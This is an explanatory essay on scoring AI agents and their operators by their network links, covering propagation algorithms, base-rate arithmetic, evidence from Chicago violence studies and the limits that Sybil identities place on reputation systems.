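# Guilt by association in network-based risk scoring of AI agents and their operators

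## What is risk scoring by association, and who would be scored?

Risk scoring by association estimates how dangerous or dishonest a party is at least partly from the records of others linked to it. The result is called an association score. Police, border, welfare and security agencies have used this method on people. Companies now sell or propose scores for AI agents, which are software built on an AI model that takes actions for someone, such as buying, posting or calling other software.

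In a hypothetical case, a small travel agency and a ticket reseller in another country rent the same booking agent from a software supplier. The agency has traded for nine years without a disputed payment. The reseller uses the agent to buy tickets with stolen cards. A week after the reseller is arrested, the travel agency's payment service refuses to process its bookings because the agency's risk score has fallen sharply. The agency has never heard of the reseller and is connected to it only through their shared supplier.

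Most of the parts for such a case exist. Experian (2026), the credit-reporting company, announced a registry in April that scores agents on their behaviour and on unspecified "other risk signals", which may or may not include links. DRD, a small vendor that registers and monitors agents, bases a quarter of an agent's trust score on its place in a network of owners, endorsements and delegations. In DRD's worked example, an agent scores 97 out of 100, and almost 24 of those points come from the network. Without them, the agent would fall from the Gold tier to Silver even if its conduct were the same. DRD's documentation shows how the score is designed, but not that it is widely used.

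### The parties and their links

A developer builds a model or an agent, and an operator deploys an agent and directs what it does. In the invented case, the supplier is a developer, and the travel agency and the reseller are both operators. One company can be both developer and operator, and an agent often has two developers, one for the underlying model and one for the software around it. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, describes a growing trade in which suppliers provide ready-made agents to organisations without the skill to build their own.

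Papers use these words differently. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "deployer" for an organisation that runs AI systems for users, such as OpenAI or Microsoft, so the travel agency might count only as a user. *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions* (Sharif, 2026) uses "developer" for whoever creates, manages and answers for an agent, which will often mean the operator. Anyone reading a rule that penalises "the developer" has to check which company that is.

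An agent cannot pay a fine or lose a livelihood. Chan, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, point out that agents are not legal entities and propose ways to tie an agent's actions to a person or company. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) suggests identifiers that connect each action to an agent and to its user, developers and deployer. Both papers aim at accountability, but the same records would also provide the data for an association score, because they show who is connected to whom.

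Seven kinds of link matter most:

| Link | Example | What it may be evidence of |
|---|---|---|
| Built by | Both booking agents come from one supplier | A shared flaw in the product |
| Deployed by | The travel agency runs its own agent | Who directs the agent |
| Owned by | One person owns two travel agencies | Common control |
| Paid by | Two operators' bills come out of one bank account | Common control, or a shared accountant |
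| Same model | Both agents run on the same AI model | Shared weaknesses, little about honesty |
| Same network address | Both agents' requests arrive from the supplier's servers | Who the supplier is |
| Has dealt with | The travel agency once bought tickets from the reseller | Cooperation, or having been cheated |

Some of these are less informative for agents than for people using their own computers. A device fingerprint, the set of technical traits by which a shop recognises a returning machine, used to point to the customer. Chargeflow, which sells fraud-prevention software, notes that when an agent places the order, the fingerprint comes from the agent platform's servers and so identifies the platform rather than the buyer. Thousands of unrelated customers can therefore appear to share a machine.

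Better identification is possible, but few agents support it. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Only seven published stable identifiers and network addresses that a website could check. Six presented themselves as an ordinary Chrome browser on a home or local connection. Only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests cryptographically, so that a website could confirm where they came from.

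Someone also has to choose what the bad record attaches to. Chan, Kolt and colleagues list several levels at which an ID could carry past incidents: one instance of a system (roughly, one chat session), one user, one version of the system, or every version. Recording the reseller's thefts against the reseller affects one business, while recording them against every version of the booking agent affects every business that rents it, before anyone has computed a score.

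### Graphs, hops and hubs

A graph is a drawing of a network in which each party is a point, or node, and each relation is a line, or link, between two nodes. A seed is a node that someone has already marked as bad, and from which risk spreads to others. The reseller becomes a seed when arrested. A hop is one step along a link, so the travel agency is two hops from the reseller, one from the reseller to the supplier and one from the supplier to the agency. The exact effect on a party's risk score depends on the algorithm, but a nearer seed generally raises it more than a distant one.

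Whether two hops is close depends on the node in the middle. The largest AI developers are hubs, meaning nodes with very many links. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, banned 11.4 million accounts between January and June 2026 for all kinds of breaches of its terms, not only fraud. Sacra, an investor research site, estimates that the company has about 40 million smaller customers and more than 11,900 that each brought in at least $100,000 over a year. Every one of these customers is two hops from a banned account, with Anthropic in the middle. Some of the bans were also mistakes. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the same six months and overturned 42,000 bans. A scoring system that used the ban list as its seeds would have treated some innocent nodes as sources of risk.

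The case for looking at links rests on homophily, the tendency of similar parties to be linked. For example, people who run frauds together share phones, flats and bank accounts. Homophily is strongest where the parties chose each other, as a fraudster chooses his accomplices. It is weaker among customers of the same software supplier, who did not choose each other.

### What a link does to the odds

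If 10 of 10,000 operators are fraudulent, the base rate (the share of the population that is truly harmful) is 0.1%.

A payment service might flag every operator whose bills are paid from a bank account that a known fraudster has also used. One of those operators could be a florist whose accountant pays all his clients' bills, including a fraudster's, from a single account. The florist is a false positive, meaning a harmless party that the system flags.

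Suppose the service flags 50 operators, and 8 of them are fraudulent. Precision is the share of flagged parties that are harmful, here 8 out of 50, or 16%. The other 42 are false positives. They make up only 0.4% of the harmless operators, so a vendor could truthfully advertise a low false positive rate even though about five in six flags were wrong.

The general rule behind these figures is short:

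posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

Odds compare the number of harmful parties with the number of harmless ones. The prior odds are the odds before anyone looks at the link, here 10 to 9,990, or 1 to 999. The likelihood ratio measures how much more common the link is among harmful parties than among harmless ones. Eight of the 10 fraudulent operators have the bank-account link (80%), as do 42 of the 9,990 harmless ones (about 0.42%), so the ratio is about 190. Multiplying the prior odds by this ratio gives the posterior odds for an operator with the link, about 190 to 999, or 8 to 42. A ratio of one would leave the odds unchanged, and a ratio below one would lower them.

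The travel agency's link to the reseller is much weaker evidence of fraud. Suppose the reseller serves 4,000 of the 10,000 operators, including 5 of the 10 fraudulent ones. Half of the fraudsters then have the link, as do 40% of everyone else, a ratio of 1.25. Having the link raises the chance that an operator is fraudulent from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 800. A service that refused all 4,000 customers would stop 5 fraudsters and turn away 3,995 honest businesses.

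Fraudsters may, however, seek out a careless supplier, in which case its customer list does carry information, but less than one might expect. Even if 9 of the 10 fraudsters used that supplier, the chance that any one customer was a fraudster would still be only about 1 in 444, because so many honest operators use it too.

Multiplying by a second likelihood ratio is valid only when the second link is separate evidence. Suppose the florist's accountant also lends clients his postal address, so that everyone with the shared bank account has the shared address too. A system that counted the two links separately would multiply by 190 twice and put the chance of fraud at about 97%. The evidence supports 16%, because both links come from using the same accountant.

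### Responsibility, leads and penalties

People use "guilt by association" loosely, and three different practices get mixed up under the name.

Holding an operator responsible for its own agent requires no likelihood ratio, because the responsibility rests on control, not resemblance. If the travel agency's agent floods a hotel with false reservations, the agency should answer for it because it chose the task, set the permissions and can switch the agent off. Reid and colleagues want an identifiable party to answer for each agent's actions, the business process it carries out and the guardrails around it. Sharif's proposal applies the same idea to money. It would cap the total daily spending of all the agents under one account. Without such a cap, an operator could escape the limit on each agent by registering hundreds of them, a trick that relies on Sybil identities, which are many accounts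 secretly run by one party. The proposal is an individual's draft posted with the Internet Engineering Task Force, a standards body that has not endorsed it, and this version lapsed in September 2026.

Control is often shared, however, and responsibility is then shared too. Staufer and colleagues describe agents that businesses assemble on HubSpot's platform as a joint product, in which neither the platform nor the business fully controls or sees the other's part. Theft complicates responsibility further. Sharif gives the example of an attacker who steals the access key of a small firm's purchasing agent and uses it to buy things. The firm may have to pay for its lax security, but the purchases are poor evidence that it is dishonest. A score that counts them as evidence of dishonesty confuses liability for the harm with a likelihood of cheating.

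Using a link as a lead for an inquiry is different from using it as grounds for a penalty, and it can be justified at much lower odds. A 16% chance of fraud is a good reason to ask 50 operators for their invoices. The florist loses an afternoon, and the inquiry clears him. The important thing is that somebody looks at his own conduct before anything serious happens to him. Whatever the payment service calls it, freezing his account for six weeks while it investigates is a penalty.

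Penalising a party for a link alone is guilt by association in the full sense. The travel agency loses its payment service, though nobody has found, or even looked for, fault in anything it did. A stronger link reduces the share of harmless parties that get hurt, but the penalty is still for someone else's record.

A payment company might answer that it may choose its customers, and that refusing 50 of them costs less than investigating them. That is reasonable if the florist can go to a competitor, but less so if the competitor consults the same registry. *The Agent Economy Is Building Itself a Credit Bureau*, a commentary published by theCUBE Research, makes this point about the new agent registries. Some of the checks run before a request reaches the seller's own software, so whoever keeps the registry can cut an agent off. The commentary also raises the good question of what recourse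 an operator has when a registry downgrades its agent, though its author's company sells certification of agent systems and gains from the worry.

### Up, down and sideways

Risk passes upward when an agent's conduct counts against its operator. This is the easiest direction to defend, because the operator usually controls the agent. The conduct can also count against the developer, which is well justified if the product was faulty, but the case is weak if a customer misused a product that worked.

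Risk passes from a developer to its customers when the developer's record counts against them. Sharif would require the body that keeps the scores to be able to freeze payments for one agent, one developer or everyone. Freezing a developer that runs its own five agents affects the party in control, but if the developer is a supplier that has registered agents for thousands of client businesses, the same freeze stops payments for all of them.

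Sometimes it is right to stop every copy of an agent. Reid and colleagues warn that one flaw can repeat identically in every copy made from the same specification. If the supplier's booking agent has a security hole, it is sensible to pause every copy until the supplier fixes it, and the travel agency has no complaint beyond the inconvenience. That pause is a judgment about the product, and it ends with the repair. The reseller's thefts are different because his agent worked as designed, so there is nothing to repair in the travel agency's copy.

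The travel agency was affected by risk that travelled sideways, between customers who have never met. The reseller's record lowered the supplier's score, which in turn lowered the scores of the supplier's other customers. A system that let risk reach the supplier but go no further would not have changed the agency's score. The agency cannot easily protect itself, since it had no way to vet the supplier's other customers and no say over whom the supplier took on. It could move to another supplier, but Staufer and colleagues found that almost all of their 30 agents run on the GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the new supplier may well connect the agency to the same hub as before.

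## How does a risk score spread through a network?

The reseller's record affected the travel agency's score through propagation, a calculation that repeatedly passes part of each node's score to the nodes linked to it. The common propagation methods share much of their mathematics. The most important difference for the party being scored is whether a node with many neighbours receives the sum of their scores or the average.

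### A score made of other people's scores

The relational neighbour classifier, a method for ranking people by suspicion, is about as simple as propagation gets. A person's score is the average of their known associates' scores, weighted by how often they have been in contact:

score of i = Σ (wᵢⱼ × score of j) ÷ Σ wᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the number of recorded contacts between persons i and j, and Σ sums over all of i's associates. A contact can be a meeting, a phone call or, in a formula used by Chicago's police, a shared arrest. Scores are fixed at 1 for people known to be bad and 0 for people known to be good. Suppose the florist has met a known fraudster six times, a customer known to be honest twice, and a stranger with a score of 0.01 twice. His score is (6 × 1 + 2 × 0 + 2 × 0.01) ÷ 10, or 0.602, which reflects nothing he has done except whom he met.

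In practice nobody knows the status of most associates. The program therefore starts them all at 0.01, recalculates everyone's score from the current scores of their associates, and repeats. Simple repetition can make the scores alternate between two sets of values, so each round moves them a slightly smaller part of the way towards the new average than the last. The program stops after 100 rounds.

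Its inventors tested it in 2005 on eleven simulated populations of roughly 1,000 to 17,000 people, generated by a simulator built for a US Department of Defense programme. Each population contained terrorists, innocent people and a starting list of suspects. The program could also look up further contacts of the people it ranked highest. In the three populations where the list contained no innocent people, all of the final top 100 were terrorists. Where 6% to 27% of the suspects were innocent, between 34 and 99 of the top 100 were terrorists. Where 65% to 77% were innocent, only 1 to 18 were terrorists, far worse than picking names at random, because the program was mostly spreading suspicion from innocent people to their innocent friends.

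Terrorists also made up an unusually large share of these populations, between 11% and 48%. In the population where 34 of the top 100 people were terrorists, a random 100 would have included 28 on average. Good results at such high base rates are weak evidence that the method would work on a population of operators in which one in a thousand is a fraudster.

The inventors also tried giving the program information about each person's own characteristics. Even when that information was almost perfect, it improved the ranking in only three of the eleven populations, because the marks spreading from the suspect list outweighed it. The travel agency's nine years without a disputed payment would be this kind of information. The inventors recommended using the scores as evidence for decisions, but thought them too weak in some populations to act on directly.

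### PageRank and EigenTrust

PageRank, Google's original method of ranking web pages, treats a link from one page to another as a vote, and gives more weight to votes from important pages. The formula is

r = α Mᵀ r + (1 − α) v

where r is the list of all the scores. M records how each page divides its vote, so a page that links to four others gives each of them a quarter. Multiplying by Mᵀ adds up what every page receives. The damping factor α, often 0.85, is the weight on links, and the remaining weight goes to v, a starting allowance that is the same for every page in the standard version. Since r appears on both sides, the program begins with a guess and repeats the calculation until the scores settle. To turn PageRank into a method for spreading guilt, a designer need only give the whole starting allowance to known offenders, who then act as seeds.

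EigenTrust applies the idea to trust between strangers. Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina, in *The EigenTrust Algorithm for Reputation Management in P2P Networks*, wanted to keep fake files out of file-sharing networks. Each computer in the network, or peer, counts its good downloads from every other peer and subtracts the bad ones. It replaces any negative total with zero and scales the rest so that they add up to one. The program then repeats

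t(new) = (1 − a) Cᵀ t(old) + a p

where C holds the scaled opinions, t is the trust that the whole network places in each peer, and p gives weight only to a few peers trusted in advance, such as those run by the network's designers. Without p, a gang whose members praised only each other could trap trust inside the gang. With it, a share a of all trust goes back to the trusted few in every round. In simulations the system greatly reduced fake downloads even when 70% of the peers were colluding, provided that none of the peers trusted in advance belonged to the gang.

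Kamvar and colleagues acknowledge that, because EigenTrust replaces negative totals with zero, you rate a peer that has cheated you the same as one you have never dealt with. EigenTrust therefore withholds trust instead of spreading guilt, but a newcomer whom nobody trusts yet may fare about the same either way.

It also assumes that a name keeps referring to the same thing. *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks* (2026) points out that methods of this kind do not handle replaced code or agents that change over time. An operator could switch a well-rated booking agent to a cheaper model overnight, and the agent would keep the reputation it had built with the old one.

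### Belief propagation

Belief propagation starts by giving every node a probability of being risky, based on its own record, or 50% if it has none. Each node then sends each neighbour a message estimating how likely that neighbour is to be risky, based on the messages from the node's other neighbours. The node leaves out the receiver's own message so that it doesn't send the receiver's information back to it. Each node multiplies the messages it receives, and the exchange continues until the messages stop changing.

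In *Asset Risk Scoring in Enterprise Network with Mutually Reinforced Reputation Propagation*, Hu, Wang and colleagues used this method at IBM to rank users, devices and websites on a large company's network of 11,790 nodes. The five users who ranked riskiest had no alerts of their own. One of them owned five devices, which had connected to spam sites 56 times, to malware sites four times and to sites that attack browsers twice. Hu and colleagues consider it an advantage that the system can single out a high-risk party "even if the entity itself was benign", which is reasonable when the score is used to decide whose devices to check first.

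The multiplication can count the same evidence more than once. Suppose a device is 95% likely to be infected, and two linked parties are 60% likely to have the same status. One such device raises its owner's risk from 50% to 59%, since 0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4 = 0.59. Five of them raise it to 86%. But if all five devices caught the same infection from one office printer, the program has counted one piece of evidence five times. A payment service might make the same mistake by counting the florist's shared bank account and shared address separately.

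### Versions for AI agents

Balija, Singal and colleagues (2025), in *The Trust Fabric*, propose registries, payments and trust scores for a large network of agents. They describe an agent's basic score as the average trust that others place in it:

TrustScoreᵢ = (1 ÷ dᵢ) Σ wᵢⱼ

The paper defines wᵢⱼ, though, as the trust that agent i places in agent j, and the sum runs over the dᵢ agents that i trusts. As printed, the formula measures how trusting an agent is, so an agent could get the highest score by trusting everyone completely. The PageRank-style formula, T = αWT + (1 − α)e, has the same problem because it uses W instead of the transpose, Wᵀ, which makes PageRank count incoming links. If the base score e is the same for everyone, all agents end up with identical scores whatever they have done. If it varies, an agent can improve its score by declaring trust in high-scoring agents. This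 is probably a notation error, but a registry that copied it would score operators on the trust their agents place in others, not the trust they receive.

Seliuchenko (2026), in *TrustFlow*, gives each agent a separate reputation for each topic, so that an agent can rank high in medicine and low in law. When one agent calls on another for a task, it passes on some of its reputation in that topic. Complaints enter with a minus sign:

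R(new) = α (M₊ᵀ R − β M₋ᵀ R) + (1 − α) T + C

R holds the agents' reputations in one topic, M₊ holds their ordinary dealings, and M₋ holds flags for problems such as spam and malice. T is a starting reputation based on what the agent has published, and C adds outside evidence, such as its standing on other platforms. A flag from a reputable party subtracts more than a flag from an obscure one. The scores are certain to settle if α(1 + β) is below 1, and it is 0.9775 with the suggested values of α = 0.85 and β = 0.15.

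A flag also harms agents that nobody has complained about. A flagged agent has less reputation to pass on, so a hotel's agent that gets many of its calls from a flagged booking agent loses some of its own score.

Seliuchenko tested the method on 50 agents in eight fields, two of them malicious. Flagging those two cut their reputations by 60% to 66% and left the ranks of the legitimate agents unchanged. Four kinds of attack by colluding agents lowered the accuracy of search results by at most four percentage points, from 78% to 74%. The accuracy test covered only ten queries with five results each, so four points amount to two results. A result counted as correct if the agent worked in the right field, whether or not it was honest, so the accuracy figures don't measure how well the system finds trustworthy agents. The tests also flagged only agents that were in fact malicious.

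RepuLink sends penalties in the opposite direction, back to whoever vouched for a party that misbehaved. Wu and Konstantinidis (2026), in *Enforcing Trust Accountability with Backward Propagation*, calculate the penalties as

π = γE(1 − g) + γ²E²(1 − g) + γ³E³(1 − g) + …

E records how each endorser divides its support among the parties it endorses. For a party with total negative feedback N, g is e^(−βN), so 1 − g rises from 0 towards 1 as negative feedback increases. The discount γ lies between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.5, someone who endorsed only a party with very high negative feedback takes a penalty of almost 0.5, and someone who endorsed only that endorser takes a penalty of almost 0.25. A matching formula rewards those who endorsed parties with positive feedback.

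In a simulation with seven invented parties, two endorsers behaved equally well, each with 60% positive ratings. The one that had endorsed a well-behaved party rose to a score of about 0.87, while the one that had endorsed a badly behaved party fell to about 0.60. The whole gap comes from association, but an endorsement is easier to defend as a basis for scoring than a shared supplier, because an endorser chose to vouch for someone. The travel agency never vouched for the reseller, though the supplier might count as having done so if a registry treated every customer contract as an endorsement.

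Wu and Konstantinidis also tested RepuLink on ratings from two Bitcoin trading sites, using trust links from Epinions, a consumer review site, as endorsements. Given one user with a high reputation and one with a low reputation, RepuLink ranked them correctly 81% of the time on one site and 85% on the other, compared with 73% and 77% for the best competing methods. The test involved no AI agents, and the "true" reputations were calculated from the ratings and endorsements. RepuLink therefore reproduced what users said about each other better than its competitors did, but the test did not check whether the users were right.

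Because penalties depend on total complaints, endorsers of a large supplier can lose more of their reward than endorsers of a small one with the same complaint rate. Suppose β is 0.01 and each complaint counts as one point. A small supplier with 10 complaints in 1,000 dealings produces a penalty signal of 0.095, while a large one with 1,000 complaints in 100,000 dealings produces a signal of almost 1. Rewards depend on totals too, and at the same sensitivity both suppliers reach a reward signal of almost 1. Endorsers of the small supplier therefore keep about nine-tenths of their reward, while endorsers of the large one keep almost none.

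### Adding or averaging

RepuLink is not alone in treating large and small parties differently. Koutra et al., in *Unifying Guilt-by-Association Approaches*, proved that belief propagation and two other popular methods, one of them a close relative of PageRank, all lead to a similar matrix problem. In outline it is

x = b + cWx, so x = (I − cW)⁻¹ b

where x is the list of scores, b holds each node's own record, W describes the links, c is the share passed on, and I is the matrix that leaves everything unchanged. A designer who has settled on this form still has to decide how to fill in W.

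Suppose two developers have the same rate of misconduct. The large one has 100 operators with one agent each, and 20 of the agents have been flagged. The small one has 5 operators with one agent each, and 1 agent has been flagged. Each developer is linked to its operators, and each operator to its agent. A flagged agent's own record is 1, and everyone else's is 0.

Suppose first that scores add up, and each link passes on 0.05 of a neighbour's score:

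score = own record + 0.05 × (sum of neighbours' scores)

If D is the developer's score, an operator with a flagged agent scores (0.05 + 0.05D) ÷ 0.9975, and any other operator scores 0.05D ÷ 0.9975. (The 0.9975 is 1 − 0.05², and accounts for the score that passes from operator to agent and back.) Adding these up for n operators and f flagged agents, and multiplying by 0.05, gives

D = 0.0025f ÷ (0.9975 − 0.0025n)

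The large developer scores 0.05 ÷ 0.7475, or about 0.067, and the small one 0.0025 ÷ 0.985, or about 0.0025. The large developer's score is 26 times as high, even though both have the same rate of misconduct. A factor of 20 comes from having 20 times as many flagged agents. The rest arises because the developer's score spreads to its operators and back to the developer.

Now suppose that half of each score comes from the node's own record and half from the average of its neighbours:

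score = ½ × own record + ½ × (average of neighbours' scores)

An operator with a flagged agent then scores (1 + 2D) ÷ 7, and any other operator 2D ÷ 7. If q is the share of agents that are flagged, D = ½ × (q + 2D) ÷ 7, which simplifies to

D = q ÷ 12

The number of operators has dropped out. With q at 20%, both developers score about 0.017.

PageRank, EigenTrust and TrustFlow use a mixture, in which each sender divides the score it passes on among its links and each receiver adds up the scores that arrive. With the same half-and-half weights, this gives D = f ÷ 12, so the large developer scores exactly 20 times worse than the small one. The large developer's size does not worsen its harmless customers' scores, though, because it divides its score among more of them.

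| Rule | Large developer | Small developer | Operator of an unflagged agent, large developer | Operator of an unflagged agent, small developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.067 | 0.0025 | 0.0034 | 0.00013 |
| Divide, then add | 1.67 | 0.083 | 0.0095 | 0.0095 |
| Average | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.0048 | 0.0048 |

Scores are comparable only within a row, and 1.67 cannot be a probability. Under simple addition, an operator who has done nothing wrong gets a risk score 26 times higher for choosing the more popular developer.

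Addition also fails when a hub is large enough. At 399 operators the denominator reaches zero, and the scores grow in every round instead of settling. Sacra estimates that Anthropic has 40 million smaller accounts. For a developer with that many customers, the designer would have to cut the share passed along each link from 5% to less than 0.016% for the scores to settle. If the same share applied to every link, hardly any risk would pass between two small firms that really were working together.

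Adding scores can still make sense. Twenty harmful agents do more damage than one, so an inspector who can make only one visit should probably choose the large developer. But while a sum is a reasonable measure of how much harm passes through a node, it doesn't reliably show how likely the next agent from that node is to be harmful, which is what a payment service wants to know before it refuses a customer. When the score represents reputation, adding also rewards parties for manufacturing links. In a simulation in *Internet 3.0* (2025), a ranking based only on usage was the easiest for a clique of five to ten agents to inflate by repeatedly calling each other.

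An average ignores how many agents it is based on. One flagged agent out of five and 20 out of 100 both give 20%, but the first is compatible with a true rate of anything from about 1% to 72%, and the second with a rate between roughly 13% and 29%. A developer can also dilute the average by registering hundreds of idle, harmless agents, and an enemy can dilute it too.

Shi and Joo (2025), in *Sybil-Resistant Service Discovery for Agent Economies*, propose TraceRank, a ranking in which a service that sells to agents gains reputation from the reputation of its payers. The formula averages over incoming payments, so ten thousand accounts with no reputation cannot raise a spam service's score, but such accounts can lower a good service's score. The formula weights each payment by the logarithm of its size, so ten payments of $1 count about as much as one of $1,000. If a new service's only income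 is a single $1,000 payment from a reputable customer, a competitor could halve the reputation the service gains from that customer by sending it ten $1 payments from an account with no reputation.

### How far risk travels

The travel agency is two hops from the reseller. How much that should count depends on how quickly the evidence fades.

Suppose 0.5% of all parties are bad, and a bad party's neighbour has a 10% chance of being bad. For the overall share to stay at 0.5%, a harmless party's neighbour must have about a 0.45% chance of being bad. If each step depends only on the one before, a party two hops from a bad one has a 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.0045 chance of being bad, or about 1.4%. At three hops, the chance is 0.014 × 0.1 + 0.986 × 0.0045, or about 0.59%.

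| Hops from a bad party | Chance of being bad | Multiple of the base rate | Parties reached, with 100 links each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20 | 100 |
| 2 | 1.4% | 2.8 | up to 9,900 |
| 3 | 0.59% | 1.2 | up to 980,100 |

By the third hop, a connection provides almost no evidence, while the number of people affected grows sharply. There could be 990,100 people within three hops, about 5,900 of them bad. The same number of people picked at random would include about 4,950 bad ones.

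Risk does not always fade smoothly with distance in real networks. Two fraudsters who have never dealt with each other may use the same money launderer, which makes the two-hop link through him stronger evidence than the calculation allows. Mostafavi, Goldenberg and Morris (2012), in *Labeling Nodes Using Three Degrees of Propagation*, compared paths of different lengths in networks of proteins, genes, Facebook friends, political blogs and patents. The best rule for predicting the gender of Facebook users gave almost no weight to direct friends, a large positive weight to two-step paths, and a large negative weight to three-step paths. Assuming that risk fades smoothly with distance is therefore a guess until someone has measured it for the kind of link in question.

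Long paths, however, carried little information. In the protein and gene networks, accuracy peaked at paths of about three steps. Mostafavi and colleagues explain this with a walker who follows links at random. After enough steps, the chance of finding the walker at a particular node depends only on how many links the node has, not on where the walk began. A score that draws heavily on long paths therefore becomes a ranking by number of links, and the largest hubs score highest whether or not anyone near them has done anything wrong.

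In *Anduin* (2026), Ramji, Zeng and colleagues at Circle, a digital-currency company, limit paths to three hops. They studied 66 million payments, worth $6.1 million in total, from a payment system used by AI agents. Each path runs from a buyer to a provider it already pays, then to another customer of that provider, and then to a new provider. Each buyer gets its own ranking, based on its own dealings, so there is no single public score. In their version, a fake customer can add no more to a provider's score than it has really paid to providers the buyer already uses.

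In the test, the new method's top-ranked provider was the next new provider paid by 22.8% of the 813 buyers. Ranking by popularity was right for only 3.7%, but simply counting shared customers did about as well as the new method, at 23.2%. The new method's advantage over the simple count was its resistance to cheating, since pushing a fake provider to first place for all 813 buyers would cost $8,259 rather than $358. The test measures whom a buyer will pay next, not whether a provider is honest. Ramji and colleagues also note that when several agents pay from one shared wallet, their histories merge, so an agent's ranking can reflect purchases it never made.

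## Why judge an agent or a person by their connections at all?

Spreading scores through a network makes sense only if links carry information about the parties they connect. Links between people in Chicago clearly carry information about their risk of one serious harm, gunshot injury.

### Shootings in Chicago

Papachristos, Wildeman and Roberto (2015), in *Tragic, but Not Random*, used six years of Chicago police records to build networks linking people who were arrested together. These networks contained less than 6% of the city's population but 70% of its nonfatal gunshot victims. The more victims a person had among their associates, the higher their own odds of gunshot injury, and this held even for associates two or three links away.

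Green, Horel and Papachristos (2017), in *Modeling Contagion Through Social Networks to Explain and Predict Gunshot Violence in Chicago*, estimated how much gun violence spread from person to person. Their network connected 138,163 people whom police had arrested between 2006 and early 2014. Of these, 9,773 were victims in a total of 11,123 shootings. In the model, each shooting raises the risk for the victim's associates, and the extra risk fades with time and distance in the network. A background rate covers shootings that would have happened anyway. The researchers attributed each shooting to the likelier of these two sources, and 63.1% were attributed to spread through the network. On average, victims were shot 125 days after the associate who had most raised their risk.

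That 63.1% depends on the model. Homophily could also explain the pattern, because people who take risks get arrested alongside others who take risks. So could shared surroundings, because two friends may live on the same dangerous block and have the same enemies. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2011) showed that researchers generally cannot separate contagion from homophily using records of who knows whom and what happened to each person, unless they have also measured the traits that brought people together.

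*A Within-Individual Examination of the Predictors of Gun Carrying During Adolescence* compared young men with themselves at different ages, so a fixed trait such as temperament cannot explain the results. Having friends who carried guns and being exposed to gun violence were among the strongest correlates of carrying one. But a young man who starts carrying a gun may also pick new friends who carry them.

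The reason connected agents behave alike doesn't matter for pure prediction, but it matters a great deal for deciding what to do. If several agents that call one another start making fraudulent payments, one may have passed malicious instructions to the rest, they may share a faulty component, or a single fraudster may own them all. Only the last explanation counts against the owner's honesty.

The Chicago studies also predicted who would be shot rather than who would shoot someone, and about 93% of the people in Green and colleagues' network were not shot during the study. The studies are good evidence that connections have predictive value, but weak support for treating a connected person as a suspect. The list that Chicago's police built on similar ideas had a much poorer record.

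### When names are cheap

A second argument for using links is that a party's own record is of little use if the party can discard it. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) models a setting where anyone can do this. Players meet in random pairs and either cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each earns 1 point. If both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can see the record attached to a name, but a player can take a new name for free and then looks exactly like a genuine newcomer.

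If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had just cheated, which would leave cheats worse off. If players can change names freely, a cheat can collect 2 points, return under a new name and be treated as a newcomer. The remedy is to treat newcomers worse. They "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them.

The payoffs determine how badly newcomers must be treated. Suppose a tenth of the players leave after each round and newcomers replace them. Cheating brings 1 extra point now, and there is a 90% chance that the cheat will still be playing in the next round. To cancel that gain, a newcomer must expect to score about 1.11 points less than an established player (0.9 × 1.11 = 1). Established players can create that gap by cheating newcomers about 58% of the time. An honest newcomer then loses about 1.05 points in the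 first round, out of an expected lifetime total of about 10, and gets roughly half of it back later by cheating newer arrivals.

Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population where mistakes happen, no stable arrangement does much better than dues. Players could instead agree to end all cooperation for good after a single act of cheating, but then one mistake or one vandal would destroy the market. Established players must do well enough to make a good reputation worth keeping, and taking points from newcomers is the least wasteful way to arrange that. Honest newcomers therefore lose points because some newcomers are returning cheats.

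An entry fee could replace the dues, but it has to deter wealthy players from cheating without excluding poor ones. In one of Friedman and Resnick's examples, a unit of money matters 100 times as much to a poor player as to a wealthy one. With the payoffs above, a fee high enough to deter the wealthy players would cost a poor player the equivalent of about 111 points, while a lifetime of play is worth only 10.

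Their preferred remedy is an identifier that each person can obtain only once per marketplace. The issuer checks who is applying, but a cryptographic technique prevents it from learning which identifier the applicant uses. This would restore full cooperation and preserve privacy without requiring information about anyone's associates. The issuer must be able to tell people apart, which is harder when the applicants are companies, because one person can register dozens of them.

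Connections, which the model does not include, offer another solution because they can help distinguish real newcomers from returning cheats. An established party may endorse a newcomer, for example, or a supposed newcomer may pay from a banned user's bank account.

### Why operators can outrun dues

A person who changes names has to build each new reputation by hand, but an agent's operator can write a program that registers a thousand accounts, run a copy of the agent behind each one, and have them all make small, honest deals at the same time. Entry requirements that consist mostly of waiting will therefore deter people more than they deter operators.

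*AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) reports that blockchain-based markets had registered more than 550,000 agent identities by October 2026. It cites a measurement study that flagged most reviewers on three such markets as likely participants in coordinated campaigns. The same study found that the median fee for submitting a review ranged from 5.5 cents on the most expensive market to 0.27 cents on the cheapest, where 10,000 reviews would cost $27.

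### Forging a whole network

An operator that can invent accounts can also invent links between them. Some scoring rules are symmetric, meaning that scores depend only on the shape of the network and not on the names of the nodes. Ordinary PageRank is one example. Cheng and Friedman (2005), in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms*, proved that no symmetric rule can prevent a cheat from improving his rank with fake identities (Sybils), unless the rule gives everyone the same score.

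The proof works by forging the entire network. Suppose a hotel has the best score in a registry, and the ticket reseller wants to match it. He creates a fake double of every other member, links the doubles to one another as the real members are linked, and joins the two networks through himself. The network now has two identical halves with the reseller in the middle. A symmetric rule has to give the fake hotel the same score as the real one, because nothing in the shape of the network distinguishes them. In practice, the cheat can do much less. Loiseau (2016) notes in *Network Economics*, in a summary of these results, that no symmetric rule is safe even when the cheat can add only one extra identity.

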